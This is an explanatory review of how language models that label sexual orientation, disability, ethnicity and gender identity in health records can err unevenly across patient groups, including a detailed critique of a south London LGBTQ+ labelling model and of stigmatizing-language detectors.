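# Social bias in language models that label sexual orientation, disability and ethnicity in health records

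## What attribute labelling is and how it can be unfair

Attribute labelling means assigning a patient to a category, such as "bisexual", "wheelchair user" or "Hispanic", based on their health record. A large hospital has millions of notes, too many for people to label by hand, so hospitals and researchers use a labelling model, a program that reads each record and outputs a category. Today that program is usually a language model, which has learned patterns of wording from large amounts of text. Sexual orientation, disability and ethnicity are sensitive attributes, meaning that disclosing or misstating them can expose someone to discrimination. Labelling models may make more mistakes, or more harmful ones, for some groups of patients than for others, which would be unfair.

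Researchers want the labels mainly to measure inequalities in care. To find out whether disabled patients get worse treatment, they need to know which patients are disabled. *Disability disclosure in healthcare settings for individuals with developmental disabilities* lists less preventive care, more misdiagnosis and higher mortality among the problems that recording disability could help hospitals detect. Staff who can see from the record that a patient has difficulty communicating can also arrange support, as *Implementation of Communication Disability Documentation and Accommodations in Primary Care* argues. Developers of medical AI need to know patients' race and ethnicity to check whether their systems work equally well for everyone.

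### What the record holds

An electronic health record contains structured fields and free text. Structured fields hold values from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis code or a choice from an ethnicity menu. Free text is what clinicians type, such as consultation notes, referral letters and discharge summaries. A computer can count the values in structured fields directly, but a person or a program has to read the free text first.

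The coded and free-text parts of a health record overlap little. *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* (Seinen, Kors and colleagues, 2025) compared them for 1.8 million patients of Dutch general practitioners. Of the medical concepts that software identified in the notes, only 13% had a code of similar meaning elsewhere in the same patient's record. Records of depression visits were especially reliant on text, with a median of one coded event and 15 concepts in the notes. Social facts are even scarcer in the codes. At a French hospital, a language model found at least one social circumstance, such as job or living situation, for 95.8% of patients, while diagnosis codes did so for 2.8%, according to *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*.

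Health records may have no field for sensitive attributes. Of 41 record systems in the survey *Sex, sexual orientation, and gender identity data collection*, 21 had a field for sexual orientation and 25 had one for gender identity. Where the questions exist, few patients answer them. At the Australian hospital in *Capturing sexual orientation and gender identity information in electronic medical records*, 5% of 272,672 patients did. Abulibdeh, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the capture of sociodemographic information in electronic medical records*, checked the summary sections of 4,375 adults' family-doctor records in Ontario and found sexual orientation for 2.5% of patients, race for 1.4% and gender identity for 0.8%. Part of the reason is that many patients do not tell their doctors. *Recording of wider determinants of health in UK primary care* cites an estimate that only half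 of gay and lesbian patients, and a smaller share of bisexual patients, have told their general practitioner their sexual orientation. It lists fear of discrimination among the barriers.

Race and ethnicity fields are filled in more often, but they are often wrong. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes how this happens in US hospitals. Clerks have guessed from a patient's appearance or surname, and many staff feel uncomfortable asking. Categories also differ between sites. In one project that pooled hospital data, some hospitals offered a single "multiracial" option while others let patients tick every box that applied. In one New York City health system, 57.9% of 2.5 million patients had no race or ethnicity on file, and 66.5% of patients who entered their own chose something different from what was already on record.

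These errors mostly affect minorities. *Consistency, completeness and external validity of ethnicity recording* (Andrews, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) examined the records of 25 million patients in England. General practices had recorded ethnicity for 78.2% of them, and adding hospital data raised that to 92.5%. Where patients had entries from both sources, the two matched for 93.5% of patients overall, but for 96.9% of White patients and only 34.8% of patients of Mixed ethnicity. In a US comparison with patients' own answers, cited in *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems*, records correctly identified 98.8% of patients who were not Black but only 70.9% of those who were. Children's records also contain errors. In one of the three health systems in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, the recorded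 race was wrong for as many as one child in five.

### Three kinds of labelling model

The oldest kind of labelling program uses keyword rules. A programmer lists terms ("wheelchair", "uses a chair") and exceptions ("no wheelchair", "mother's wheelchair"), and the program assigns the label wherever a term appears outside an exception.

The second kind is a small language model that researchers train for the task. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example. It first learns general patterns of language by predicting hidden words in a large body of text. Human annotators then label passages from real notes, and researchers train the model further to match those labels, which is called fine-tuning. The model learns whatever distinguishes passages with different labels, including cues that no annotator had in mind.

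Large general models, such as those behind chatbots, can label notes without further training. The researcher writes instructions that define the categories, perhaps adds a few worked examples, and supplies the note. *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies that looked for social circumstances in text, about a fifth of which used large language models. Few of the studies had systematically examined bias.

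### Counting the errors

Researchers score a labelling model by comparing its output with reference labels, which they take as correct. These labels come either from annotators who read the same notes or from the patients themselves. In the invented example below, 40 of 1,000 patients use a wheelchair.

| | Model assigns the label | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a wheelchair | 24 | 16 | 40 |
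| Does not | 12 | 948 | 960 |

The false-negative rate is the share of wheelchair users the model misses, here 16 of 40, or 40%. Many papers report recall, also called sensitivity, which is the share the model finds, here 60%. The false-positive rate is the share of the other patients who wrongly get the label, here 12 of 960, or 1.25%. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, here 24 of 36, or 67%. The F1 score, a common summary, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 0.63.

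Precision depends heavily on how common the attribute is. If wheelchair use were a tenth as common, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 16%, so most people labelled as wheelchair users would not use one.

An evaluator compares groups by filling in the same table for each. An error gap is the difference between two groups in the false-negative or false-positive rate. If the model missed 40% of the women who use wheelchairs and 10% of the men who do, the gap in the false-negative rate would be 30 percentage points. Equalized odds means that both error rates are the same in every group.

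*Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records* (Wang, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) compares keyword rules with several OpenAI models at finding facts about matters such as housing, work and food in 226 passages from Boston-area hospital notes. The rules had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68. GPT-5, given five worked examples, had the same precision and a recall of 0.84. The rules failed to identify a patient who "owns multiple homes" as having secure housing. A smaller model, o4-mini, sometimes assigned a label on evidence that was suggestive but fell short of what the guidelines required. For a sensitive attribute, that error is more worrying than a missed label. The recall figures are probably too high, because the researchers selected the passages with the rules' own search patterns, so the test left out any wording those patterns didn't cover.

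The ranking of methods also changes with the attribute. Abulibdeh and colleagues tested how well programs could detect whether a record mentioned an attribute at all. For sexual orientation, keyword rules scored higher than two simple trained classifiers, with an F1 of 0.81 against 0.64 for the better of the two. For race, the rules scored lower, 0.36 against 0.67, presumably because "black" and "white" appear in medical notes for many reasons unrelated to race.

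### Three ways labels become uneven

Uneven recording occurs when clinicians write down an attribute more often for one group than for another. For example, a doctor might write "Gay man, 34, sprained ankle at football", but would probably write only "Man, 34" if the patient were straight. In the Ontario records, 28 of the 62 men with a recorded orientation were homosexual, far above any plausible share of the population. Structured questions can also be asked unevenly. Powers, Shaheen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Redundancy and Biases in EHR Social Determinants of Health Data Screening*, studied 1.8 million patients of a North Carolina health system. Staff were more likely to ask women than men many of the standard social questions, and they asked Black patients about money and transport more often than they asked White patients. Improving the model cannot fix uneven recording,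 because even a model that read every note perfectly would find many of the gay men and almost none of the straight ones.

A model can also be unfair when the note states the attribute but the model misreads it more often for one group than another. For example, a rule that looks for "gay", "lesbian" and "bisexual" would miss the patient in the invented note "Came out as bi last year, family supportive." If clinicians tend to write "gay" in full and shorten "bisexual", the rule will have a higher false-negative rate for bisexual patients, even though the notes are equally informative about both groups.

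Lastly, the model may guess from a shortcut, a cue that went with the label in the training text without being evidence for it. For example, a model may label a man gay because his record reads "Shares a flat with a male friend, asks for an HIV test", though neither detail shows his orientation. Such cues are common. In *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, the sleep-related keywords that clinicians used in children's notes were enough to predict race or ethnicity, most clearly when distinguishing Black from White children. Mentioning a patient's identity can also change the labels a model assigns. In *Large language models to identify social determinants of health*, the models sometimes changed their labels when researchers inserted demographic words into a sentence.

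Which of these problems a study can detect depends on its reference labels. Annotators who read the notes cannot label what nobody wrote down, so the results don't show uneven recording. Using patients' own answers as the reference does show it, but then every attribute missing from the record counts as one the model missed.

### What the labels can do to people

A correct label can also do harm. A patient may confide something to one clinician, who mentions it in the middle of a long note. Labelling turns that remark into an entry that anyone with access to the records can find by searching. Health workers do pass on such information. One student in *Nursing students and role modeled behavior while caring for LGBTQ + people* described a nurse telling a group of trainees, for no clinical reason, that a patient was a transgender woman.

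A false positive puts untrue and possibly stigmatizing information into the record. *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* describes stigma as a signal that a person is worth less and so deserves worse treatment, and notes that records increasingly move between hospitals. Wrong entries are also hard to remove. Clinicians copy old text into new notes, which residents in *Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* blamed for spreading bias and stigma, and patients in *Users' Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records* generally found it difficult to get mistakes corrected. Records can also be badly wrong when no model is involved. *The provenance of trans/gender* describes a psychiatric case in which staff misidentified the patient's sex and gender identity so thoroughly that the paper could not reconstruct the basic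 facts from the file.

When a model misses a patient's disability (a false negative), the hospital does not offer that patient an accommodation, and a study that recruits from the labels does not contact them. *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* (Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues, 2024) calls such exclusion allocative harm, the systematic denial of opportunities or resources, and distinguishes it from representational harm, which covers stigma and stereotyping. The review found that fairness research on clinical text had mostly looked at gender, race and age and neglected disability.

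Finally, wrong labels distort the statistics about inequality that they are collected to produce. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* (Reid, Obure and colleagues, 2023) compared hospital data with birth certificates, where mothers typically report their own race, for 727,079 births in Florida. Hospitals correctly recorded 28.2% of American Indian or Alaska Native mothers and recorded 30.3% as Asian or Pacific Islander. Only about a quarter of the women whom hospitals recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native were in that group according to their birth certificates. The group's complication rate in the hospital data was therefore mostly a rate for other women, and it was 78.7% higher than the rate based on birth certificates. Statewide rates for the larger groups barely changed. These errors came from hospital registration, but a labelling model with the same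 error rates would distort the figures in the same way.

### Why high accuracy can hide all of this

Accuracy is the share of all labels, positive and negative, that are correct. For a rare attribute, nearly all the correct labels are negative. The model in the invented table has an accuracy of 97.2%, but a program that never assigned the label would score 96%.

A model that scores well on test passages can still mislabel patients. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model's labels with what 414 patients had said in a confidential survey. The model had F1 scores above 0.90 on annotated test passages. Its labels for unstable housing were 94.7% accurate against the survey, but it missed all 22 patients who reported the problem. Its labels for drug use were 85.7% accurate, but it missed all 15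 patients who reported using drugs and labelled as drug users 44 patients who had not reported using any.

Not every missed case was the model's error. The team reviewed 60 missed cases across six topics and found only four in which the model had clearly failed to extract something visible in the note, although 20 of the linked notes were too short to judge. Some patients had evidently given the clinic and the survey different answers. Of the 18 who reported abuse in the confidential survey, only one had also reported it in the hospital's own questionnaire. With so few positive cases, the exact percentages are not very reliable.

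The same problem weakens the study's comparison between groups. Agreement between the model and the survey is a measure of accuracy, and most of it came from patients who had no problem to report. Two groups could therefore have the same agreement rate and very different false-negative rates. The team found broadly similar agreement by race, sex and age, and concluded from this that the model's failings were general. On physical inactivity, one of the two topics where a difference between groups was statistically significant, the model found none of the true cases among Black patients.

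## LGBTQ+ status in south London mental health records

The South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust provides mental healthcare for an area of about 1.3 million people. The structured fields in its records include a sexual orientation for only 4% of patients, and the gender field offers only female, male, other and not known. Clinicians' notes and letters contain more of this information. In *Development of a natural language-processing application for LGBTQ+ status*, Heslin, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) trained a BERT model to find passages showing that a patient is lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer (LGBTQ+). The model has a single yes-or-no output for the whole group, so it does not distinguish a bisexual woman from a transgender man.

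### From search terms to a trained model

The team had de-identified records for about 500,000 people, too many to read, so they began by searching for words that might signal LGBTQ+ status. They collected terms from earlier labelling studies, systematic reviews and websites, and two academics who specialise in LGBTQ+ research edited the list. The team then shortened it with wildcards, so that one pattern matched any word containing "sexual". For each match they kept the term and 100 characters on either side.

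The first list of search terms was too broad. Annotators read 6,181 passages and found 5,529 (about 90%) irrelevant, even though a script had already removed common irrelevant phrases. The team then searched again with much more specific terms.

The final sample had 10,000 passages. The script marked 3,937 of them irrelevant, for example where "straight" appeared in "he went straight to work". Two annotators independently read each of the other 6,063, and a third settled their disagreements.

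| Final label | Passages |
|---|---|
| LGBTQ+ | 1,449 |
| Not LGBTQ+ | 501 |
| Unclear | 293 |
| Irrelevant, according to annotators | 3,820 |
| Irrelevant, according to the script | 3,937 |

For training, the team merged everything below the top row into a single "no" category. They fine-tuned BERT on 8,000 passages, giving extra weight to the rarer positive ones, and tested it on the other 2,000. The model had a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.94. Of the 305 positive passages in the test set, it found about 284 and missed about 21. It also wrongly labelled about 15 other passages as positive.

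In their discussion, Heslin and colleagues give the F1 as 0.96 without explaining the difference. The higher figure may be an average over both categories, since the F1 was 0.94 for positive passages and 0.99 for the rest. Either figure could be somewhat too high. The team does not mention keeping each patient's passages together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so some of the test wording may also have appeared in the training data through copied notes.

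### A lower score at deployment

The team then ran the model over the whole database, and an outside validator checked 100 randomly selected sentences. The model's accuracy on these was 84%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 90%. Its accuracy on the test passages works out at about 98%, and a drop of that size is very unlikely to be due to chance.

How serious the 16% error rate is depends on which sentences the validator saw, and Heslin and colleagues do not state what they drew the sample from. If they sampled only sentences that the model had labelled positive, its precision is 84%, and about 26,000 of the 164,480 positive mentions it found in the database are wrong. If they sampled from all sentences containing a search term, most were probably negative, and 84% would be a poor result because a program that never assigned the label might do as well. Such a program would have been right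 85% of the time on the test passages.

### How far the annotators agreed

Some of the model's apparent errors may reflect disagreement between the human annotators. The two annotators chose the same category for 76.2% of the passages they read. Agreement rose to 90% once the team merged the categories into yes and no.

Even 90% is lower than it sounds, because most of the passages were negative. The annotators still disagreed about 586 passages, where one saw an LGBTQ+ patient and the other did not, and only 1,449 passages ended up positive. If one annotator's answers were scored against the other's, as if the first were a model, the F1 would be somewhere between 0.75 and 0.83. (This assumes that the third annotator ruled only on disagreements.)

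The model's F1 of 0.94 measures how well it reproduces the labels after the third annotator's rulings. It had been trained on 8,000 passages settled in the same way, so it had learned how the team tended to decide hard cases. The score doesn't show whether those decisions were right, because nobody checked them with the patients. Another team might have labelled the same 586 passages differently and given the same model a lower score.

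The annotators had particular trouble when a patient's statement about sexuality or gender might have been part of a delusion, and when the 200 or so characters of text did not show whether the words referred to the patient or to someone else. The possibly delusional statements presumably come mostly from patients with psychosis, which would make the reference labels for those patients less reliable than for others. Heslin and colleagues do not report annotator agreement by diagnosis.

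### Who counts as LGBTQ+

The team wrote seven annotation rules but found that the wording of the notes varied so much that the rules were enough to label only a small share of passages. Several of the rules define who counts as LGBTQ+.

Heslin and colleagues count a patient who is questioning their sexuality as positive. This makes sense in a study of support for young people, but they also label anyone with at least one positive mention, at any date, as LGBTQ+. Someone who wondered about their sexuality at 15 would still have the label at 40. They acknowledge that the model cannot account for changes over time.

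Patients also count as positive if they use or contact LGBTQ+ services, or if a clinician has referred them to one. Patients who go to an LGBTQ+ event do not, because the team judged this to be too little information. Counting referrals but not events is hard to defend, since a referral shows what the clinician believed and the patient may never have followed it up. One of the model's typical misses was a passage about it being "possible to access LGBTQ+ services", which is a miss only because referrals count as positive.

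Anything that seems to be part of a delusion counts as irrelevant, such as a patient's report that people on television are discussing him being gay. This rule prevents some false labels, but a man can be gay and also have delusions about it. If his orientation comes up only in that context, the correct label under the rule is "not LGBTQ+", and a model that leaves him out is scored as correct. Any resulting gap between patients with and without psychosis is built into the reference labels, so scores based on them cannot show it.

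The group of people counted also depends on whether sexual orientation is measured by identity, behaviour or attraction. Heslin and colleagues cite a British survey in which 6.5% of men and 11.5% of women reported same-sex attraction, but only 2.5% of men and 2.4% of women identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual. The mismatch between identity and behaviour varies with gender, age and education. A label based on stated identity therefore misses a larger share of some groups than of others.

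### The model's typical mistakes

Most false positives came from text about someone other than the patient or about LGBTQ+ people in general. The model labelled one patient LGBTQ+ because of "brother bullied for being gay", and another because of "peers calling him gay". It also made mistakes on questionnaires and information sheets that staff had pasted into the notes, and on a patient who had "claimed to be gay, later denied it". These errors are probably more common for patients such as a boy whose classmates use "gay" as an insult or a child with two mothers, because their notes contain more such sentences than most.

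The false negatives included passages that named more than one orientation, such as "heterosexual and bisexual", and others that vaguely mentioned a patient discussing their sexuality. Clinicians may well name two orientations when they describe a bisexual patient or someone whose identity has changed. If so, the model misses bisexual patients more often than gay patients. The test could not have detected this, because the annotators gave both groups the same label.

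Long records make false positives more likely, because one positive mention is enough to label a patient. The false-positive rate on the test passages was about 1%. If errors were independent, a straight patient with 30 passages containing a search term would have roughly a one-in-four chance of being wrongly labelled. People with severe or long-lasting illness tend to have the most notes. Among patients under the trust's care on 1 July 2019, personality disorder was the main diagnosis for 10.5% of those with the label and 3.9% of those without it. That difference may be partly real and partly a result of record length. Requiring two separate mentions would remove many isolated errors, but the team does not report how many patients had only one.

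### Patients described in other words

The recall of 0.93, like the recall figures in the Boston study, covers only passages that the researchers' own search found. If "husband" is not one of the search terms, a note that reads "Lives with his husband, who attended the appointment" does not count as a miss. Heslin and colleagues state that their figures describe the model alone, not the search and model together.

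The true recall could be much lower. If the search terms caught 70% of the relevant passages, the combined recall would be about 65%. The 70% is hypothetical, because estimating the real figure would require sampling notes from outside the search results, which the team did not do. They also did not estimate how many genuine mentions they lost when they narrowed the list.

Such losses could differ between groups. Clinicians may use explicit terms for a young man who describes himself as gay, but write only "lives with a friend" for a woman of 80. Vocabulary also changes over time. In *Temporal and Geographic Patterns of Documentation of Sexual Orientation and Gender Identity*, Workman, Goulet and colleagues found that most terms for sexual orientation and gender identity became more common in US veterans' notes, especially after the military stopped discharging openly gay personnel. A fixed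 list of terms may therefore work better on recent notes than on old ones. The same applies to keyword searches, such as the one Bjarnadottir, Bockting and colleagues ran on 862,715 notes on home-care patients in Manhattan.

### No error rates by group

Heslin and colleagues report no error rates by ethnicity, age or diagnosis, and none for lesbian, gay, bisexual or transgender patients separately. They write that performance may vary between LGBTQ+ subgroups and that they plan to study this.

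The test set was too small for most such comparisons. Black African patients made up 4.4% of the people the model labelled LGBTQ+ across the whole database. At the same proportion, about 13 of the 305 positive test passages would come from their records. If the model missed one of those 13 passages, its false-negative rate for the group would be 8%, and if it missed two, the rate would be 15%.

Of 40,079 patients under the trust's care on the 2019 date, the model labelled 3,886 (9.7%) as LGBTQ+. Heslin and colleagues describe the ethnic mix of labelled and unlabelled patients as fairly similar. Calculated from their counts, the share labelled was 10.9% among White British patients, 9.0% among Black African patients and 7.4% among Indian patients. These percentages don't measure the model's errors, because the lower figure for Indian patients could mean that fewer of them are LGBTQ+, that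 fewer told a clinician, or that the model missed more of those who did.

In the same table, only 3.8% of patients with no recorded ethnicity received the label. These patients probably have thin records, so the low figure looks like a result of uneven recording. The model also labelled only 75 of the 152 patients whose gender field read "other". That field is a crude guide to who is transgender or non-binary, but a search that worked well for these patients should probably have found more than half of them.

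### Other studies that label sexual orientation

The largest body of related work uses the records of the US Veterans Health Administration. In *Evaluation of Suicide Mortality Among Sexual Minority US Veterans*, Lynch, Gatsby and colleagues (2020) used diagnosis codes and a program that read notes with rules and trained classifiers. As in London, one mention was enough to label a veteran as lesbian, gay or bisexual, and 96,893 of 8.2 million veterans received the label. The suicide rate in this group was 82.5 per 100,000 person-years, compared with 37.7 in an earlier study of all veterans who used the service.

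Uneven recording could distort that comparison in either direction. Until 2011, service members who revealed that they were gay risked discharge, and many veterans remained reluctant to tell their doctors. Lynch and colleagues point out that people who conceal their orientation tend to have worse mental health, so leaving them out may make the risk look too low. But clinicians may ask more about relationships when a patient is already in crisis. People at high risk of suicide would then be more likely to receive the label, and the rate would look too high.

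The more recent *LGBTQ+ status and sex of record in Veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder* (Workman, Goulet and colleagues, 2025) used labels taken from text for 277,539 veterans, 27.4% of whom had the LGBTQ+ label. Workman, Goulet and colleagues write that any misclassification "would have been small and non-differential", meaning that the error rates were the same in the groups they compared. They support this only by citing *A Prototype Application to Identify LGBT Patients in Clinical Notes* (Workman, Goulet and colleagues, 2020), and they report no check on the veterans in the new study. The error rates may have differed, because veterans with the label averaged 57.6 outpatient visits and the others 47.8, so the labelled veterans probably had more notes in which a program could correctly or incorrectly find a mention.

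Rule-based programs can also score well on one measure but less well on another. *A Computable Phenotype for the Identification of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2024) tested sets of rules for finding lesbian, gay and bisexual patients against 537 manually reviewed charts. One set found every such patient, another had a precision of 0.982, and a third had the highest F1, at 0.875. These headline results pool all three groups.

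Researchers in British Columbia went further and guessed orientation from other facts. For *A Computable Phenotype Model for Classification*, they trained a statistical model on laboratory and administrative records to identify men who have sex with men, using cues such as past gonorrhoea or syphilis, recent HIV tests and living in certain neighbourhoods. The model correctly identified 72% of these men and excluded 94% of the others. When they applied it to men of unknown status, it labelled 12% of the cohort. If its error rates held there, almost half of those labels were wrong. Because it relies on these cues, the model is likely to miss a gay man who has never had a sexual health test and to label a straight man who has been treated for syphilis.

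None of the results described here compares false-negative or false-positive rates between groups of patients, so they don't show whether error rates differ by sexual orientation. *Calibrated?* (2026) found that describing a patient as homosexual affected large general models' accuracy and confidence on medical questions, and that the pattern was much the same with the word "gay". Answering medical questions is a different task from labelling notes, but the finding is a reason to test large models carefully before using them as labellers.

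### Using the labels

Researchers already use such labels to study inequality. In *Prevalent Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Among Veterans by Sexual Orientation*, Streed, Duncan and colleagues (2024) compared heart disease between groups of veterans whose orientation a program had identified from their notes. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Using Natural Language Processing–Derived LGBTQ+ Status to Quantify Inequalities* describes Heslin's follow-on project, which will compare access to care, treatment and outcomes between LGBTQ+ patients and others, and examine inequalities across demographic and clinical groups. The trust has posted the project's aims but no results.

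The published tests of the model, which the trust describes as validated, scored passages, but the project needs correct labels for patients. Comparisons across ethnic groups also depend on the missing error rates. Suppose that 20% of LGBTQ+ patients and 10% of other patients drop out of treatment, whatever their ethnicity. If 10% of the White patients and 40% of the Black patients labelled LGBTQ+ are false positives, the dropout rates in these labelled groups will be 19% and 16%. The project would then report a smaller inequality between LGBTQ+ and other patients among Black patients than among White patients, although the true inequality is the same.

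Patients have had little say in whether researchers should create these labels. The London team did not seek individual consent, although it excluded people who had opted out of research. A committee chaired by a patient approved the study. Blosnich (2023), in *Costs of (In)visibility*, argues that researchers must weigh the benefits of making sexual and gender minorities visible against the threats, particularly in data tied to the services people receive.

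The universities of Oxford and Liverpool are running a consultation called PARQAIR-MH (Participatory Queer AI Research for Mental Health) to establish what LGBTQI+ people consider acceptable. It is a Delphi survey, in which participants answer a questionnaire that the organisers revise after each round. Participants include LGBTQI+ people who have used mental health services or cared for someone who has, along with professionals. According to the University of Oxford, they will consider how staff should record sexual orientation and gender identity, who may use the data, and for what purposes. One proposed use is finding gaps in services, which is also the London project's aim. Another is building AI tools that recommend treatment. The project received ethical approval in July 2023, and the university's account still describes the resulting guidance as forthcoming.

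## Gender identity and stigmatizing language in patient notes

The London model gave transgender patients the same label as gay, lesbian and bisexual patients. Other programs look only for transgender and gender-diverse patients. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 of them, and 19 used rules based on diagnosis codes, prescriptions, sex and gender fields or keywords in notes. The exception was a 2023 model that Hua and colleagues built at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, from a version of BERT trained on medical text.

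Hua and colleagues tested their model on two sets of patients. It had an F1 of 0.917 on the first set, which had 3,150 patients, half of them transgender or gender-diverse. On the second set, which had 200 patients, 90% of them transgender or gender-diverse, the F1 was 0.969. Gronsbell and colleagues report a slightly higher F1 of 0.98 for what appears to be the second set, with a recall of 0.97 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. These scores are high, but both sets have a much larger share of transgender and gender-diverse patients than an ordinary hospital does.

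### Precision when few patients are transgender

In Canada's 2021 census, 0.33% of people were transgender, according to Rytz, King and colleagues (2025), in *Validating a Case Definition for Transgender Adults Using Administrative Data*. Among 100,000 such people, a model with a recall of 0.97 would find 320 of the 330 who are transgender. If it also wrongly labelled 10% of the others, it would add 9,967 false positives, and its precision would be about 3%. The general formula is:

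precision = (recall × share) ÷ (recall × share + false-positive rate × (1 − share))

Here "share" means the proportion of patients who have the attribute. The table applies the formula with a recall of 0.97 throughout.

| Share with the attribute | Precision if the false-positive rate is 10% | If it is 1% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in the set of 200 | 99% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
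| 50%, as in the set of 3,150 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 91% |
| 0.33% | 3% | 24% | 76% |

Nobody knows which column applies to Hua's model. The 10% rate comes from about 20 patients who were not transgender, so the model made roughly two mistakes. All of these patients had a gender-related keyword in their records, and the model would presumably make mistakes less often on patients without one.

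Rules based on codes and prescriptions show the same effect in real data. At Fenway Health, a Boston health centre that specialises in LGBTQ+ care, one set of rules found 87% of transgender patients, wrongly labelled about 1.3% of other patients as transgender, and had a precision of 89%. Together, these figures imply that about a tenth of the patients were transgender. If the share were as low as in the Canadian census, the same rules would have a precision of about 18%. In a study that Gronsbell and colleagues also review, DeVone and colleagues compared diagnosis codes with the self-reported gender of 1.5 million US veterans. The false-positive rate rounded to zero, but the precision was 48%. Some of the apparent false positives may be transgender veterans who did not want to say so on an official form.

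Rytz and colleagues used rules based on diagnosis codes and hormone prescriptions to identify transgender people in Alberta. The rules labelled 1.04% of the population as transgender, while the census figure was 0.30%. If the census is right, at most 29% of the labels are correct. The researchers suspect that the census figure is too low, because some people do not want to tell the government that they are transgender and others have a relative fill in the form. In a check at one clinic, the rules wrongly labelled 47 patients as transgender women, 33 of whom were transgender men. A hospital that acted on the labels of those 33 patients would misgender them, despite having correctly identified them as transgender.

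Few of these studies can show which patients were missed, and 11 of the 20 in the review measured only precision, which does not count them. Researchers who have compared groups have found differences, such as a program for HIV clinics in the Bronx that was significantly less accurate for Hispanic patients. *Impact of Gender Identity Field in the Veterans Health Administration* (2025) found that transgender veterans who reported their own gender identity were younger and more racially diverse than those identified only by diagnosis codes. The veterans who reported their own identity were also at lower risk of nearly every health condition examined, so a study that relied on the codes would make transgender veterans look less healthy than they are. *Incident Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Among Veterans by Gender Identity* instead took the gender identity of over a million veterans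 from a language-processing program.

### Stigmatizing language about gender-expansive patients

*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* (Xue, Chayko and Singh, 2026) tests whether models detect stigmatizing language equally well in different patients' notes. The models label a note's language, not the patient's identity. The researchers established identity separately, by keyword search and reading, so they could compare error rates. They use "gender-expansive" for people whose gender identity or expression goes beyond the male/female binary, including transgender and non-binary people.

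The notes come from MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and date from 2008 to 2019. A keyword search of 331,794 notes produced 377 candidates. The team read these and excluded 11 in which the keywords did not refer to the patient, leaving 366 notes on gender-expansive patients to compare with 388 notes on other patients.

Annotators marked a note as stigmatizing if it contained any of several kinds of language, including doubts about the patient's credibility or cooperation, remarks such as "medication non-compliance", and negative descriptions of behaviour such as "Pt agitated". They also counted misgendering, which is the use of pronouns, names or other words that contradict the patient's stated gender. Of the 366 notes on gender-expansive patients, 228 (62.3%) were stigmatizing, compared with 99 of the 388 other notes (25.5%).

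Xue and colleagues ran every analysis with and without misgendering, because clinicians very rarely misgender patients who are not gender-expansive. Excluding misgendering makes the comparison between the groups more even, but it ignores the most common kind of stigmatizing language in the gender-expansive group, which appeared in 152 of the 366 notes. Without misgendering, 41.8% of that group's notes still contained stigmatizing language, and the difference between the groups fell from 37 to 16 percentage points. After adjustment for age, race and language, the odds of stigmatizing language were 4.87 times as high for gender-expansive patients with misgendering included and 2.12 times as high without it.

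The smaller disparity may partly reflect differences in illness. The team did not adjust for psychiatric conditions, drug use or severity, any of which could lead a clinician to write about agitation or missed treatment. They also treated several notes on one patient as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. They report checking the results by repeatedly drawing 307 notes from each group, matched on age, race and language. But only 44 of the other patients' notes concerned people under 30, compared with 168 of the gender-expansive patients' notes. Matching on the published age bands would leave at most 180 notes in each group, so either the age counts or the description of the check is wrong.

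### Error rates for each model

The team trained ten models on 80% of the notes and tested them on the other 151. In the test set, 45 of the 72 notes about gender-expansive patients were stigmatizing, as were 20 of the 79 about other patients. Several models were versions of Longformer, which resembles BERT but can process much longer notes. Three of these versions had first gone through one, two or three stages of training on other material. The error rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, with misgendering included.

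| Model | Missed: gender-expansive | Missed: other | Wrongly flagged: gender-expansive | Wrongly flagged: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | 20% | 30% | 52% | 20% |
| Longformer, one earlier stage | 29% | 10% | 22% | 14% |
| Longformer, two earlier stages | 27% | 15% | 22% | 12% |
| Longformer, three earlier stages | 22% | 15% | 26% | 10% |
| BERT | 18% | 35% | 52% | 8% |
| ClinicalBERT | 24% | 25% | 37% | 22% |
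| Support vector machine | 20% | 50% | 26% | 12% |
| Random forest | 36% | 65% | 22% | 5% |
| Logistic regression | 20% | 50% | 26% | 14% |
| Naive Bayes | 36% | 70% | 22% | 8% |

All ten models had a higher false-positive rate for notes about gender-expansive patients than for notes about other patients. BERT wrongly flagged 14 of the 27 neutral notes about gender-expansive patients as stigmatizing, compared with 5 of the 59 neutral notes about other patients. This is probably because most training notes about gender-expansive patients were stigmatizing, so a model could score well by treating words such as "transgender" as a sign of stigma.

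The pattern in missed notes is less consistent. Xue and colleagues conclude that advanced models are less sensitive to stigmatizing language about gender-expansive patients. Among the models trained on these notes, this was true only of the three versions of Longformer with earlier stages. The other seven missed a larger share of the stigmatizing notes about other patients, although the difference was negligible for ClinicalBERT. Only 20 stigmatizing notes were about gender-expansive patients, so each missed note adds five percentage points to the miss rate for that group.

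These errors would distort a study of the disparity. In the test set, the share of notes that annotators labeled stigmatizing differed by 37 percentage points between the groups. The difference would be 48 points with BERT's labels and 29 points with those of the most accurate model, Longformer with three earlier stages.

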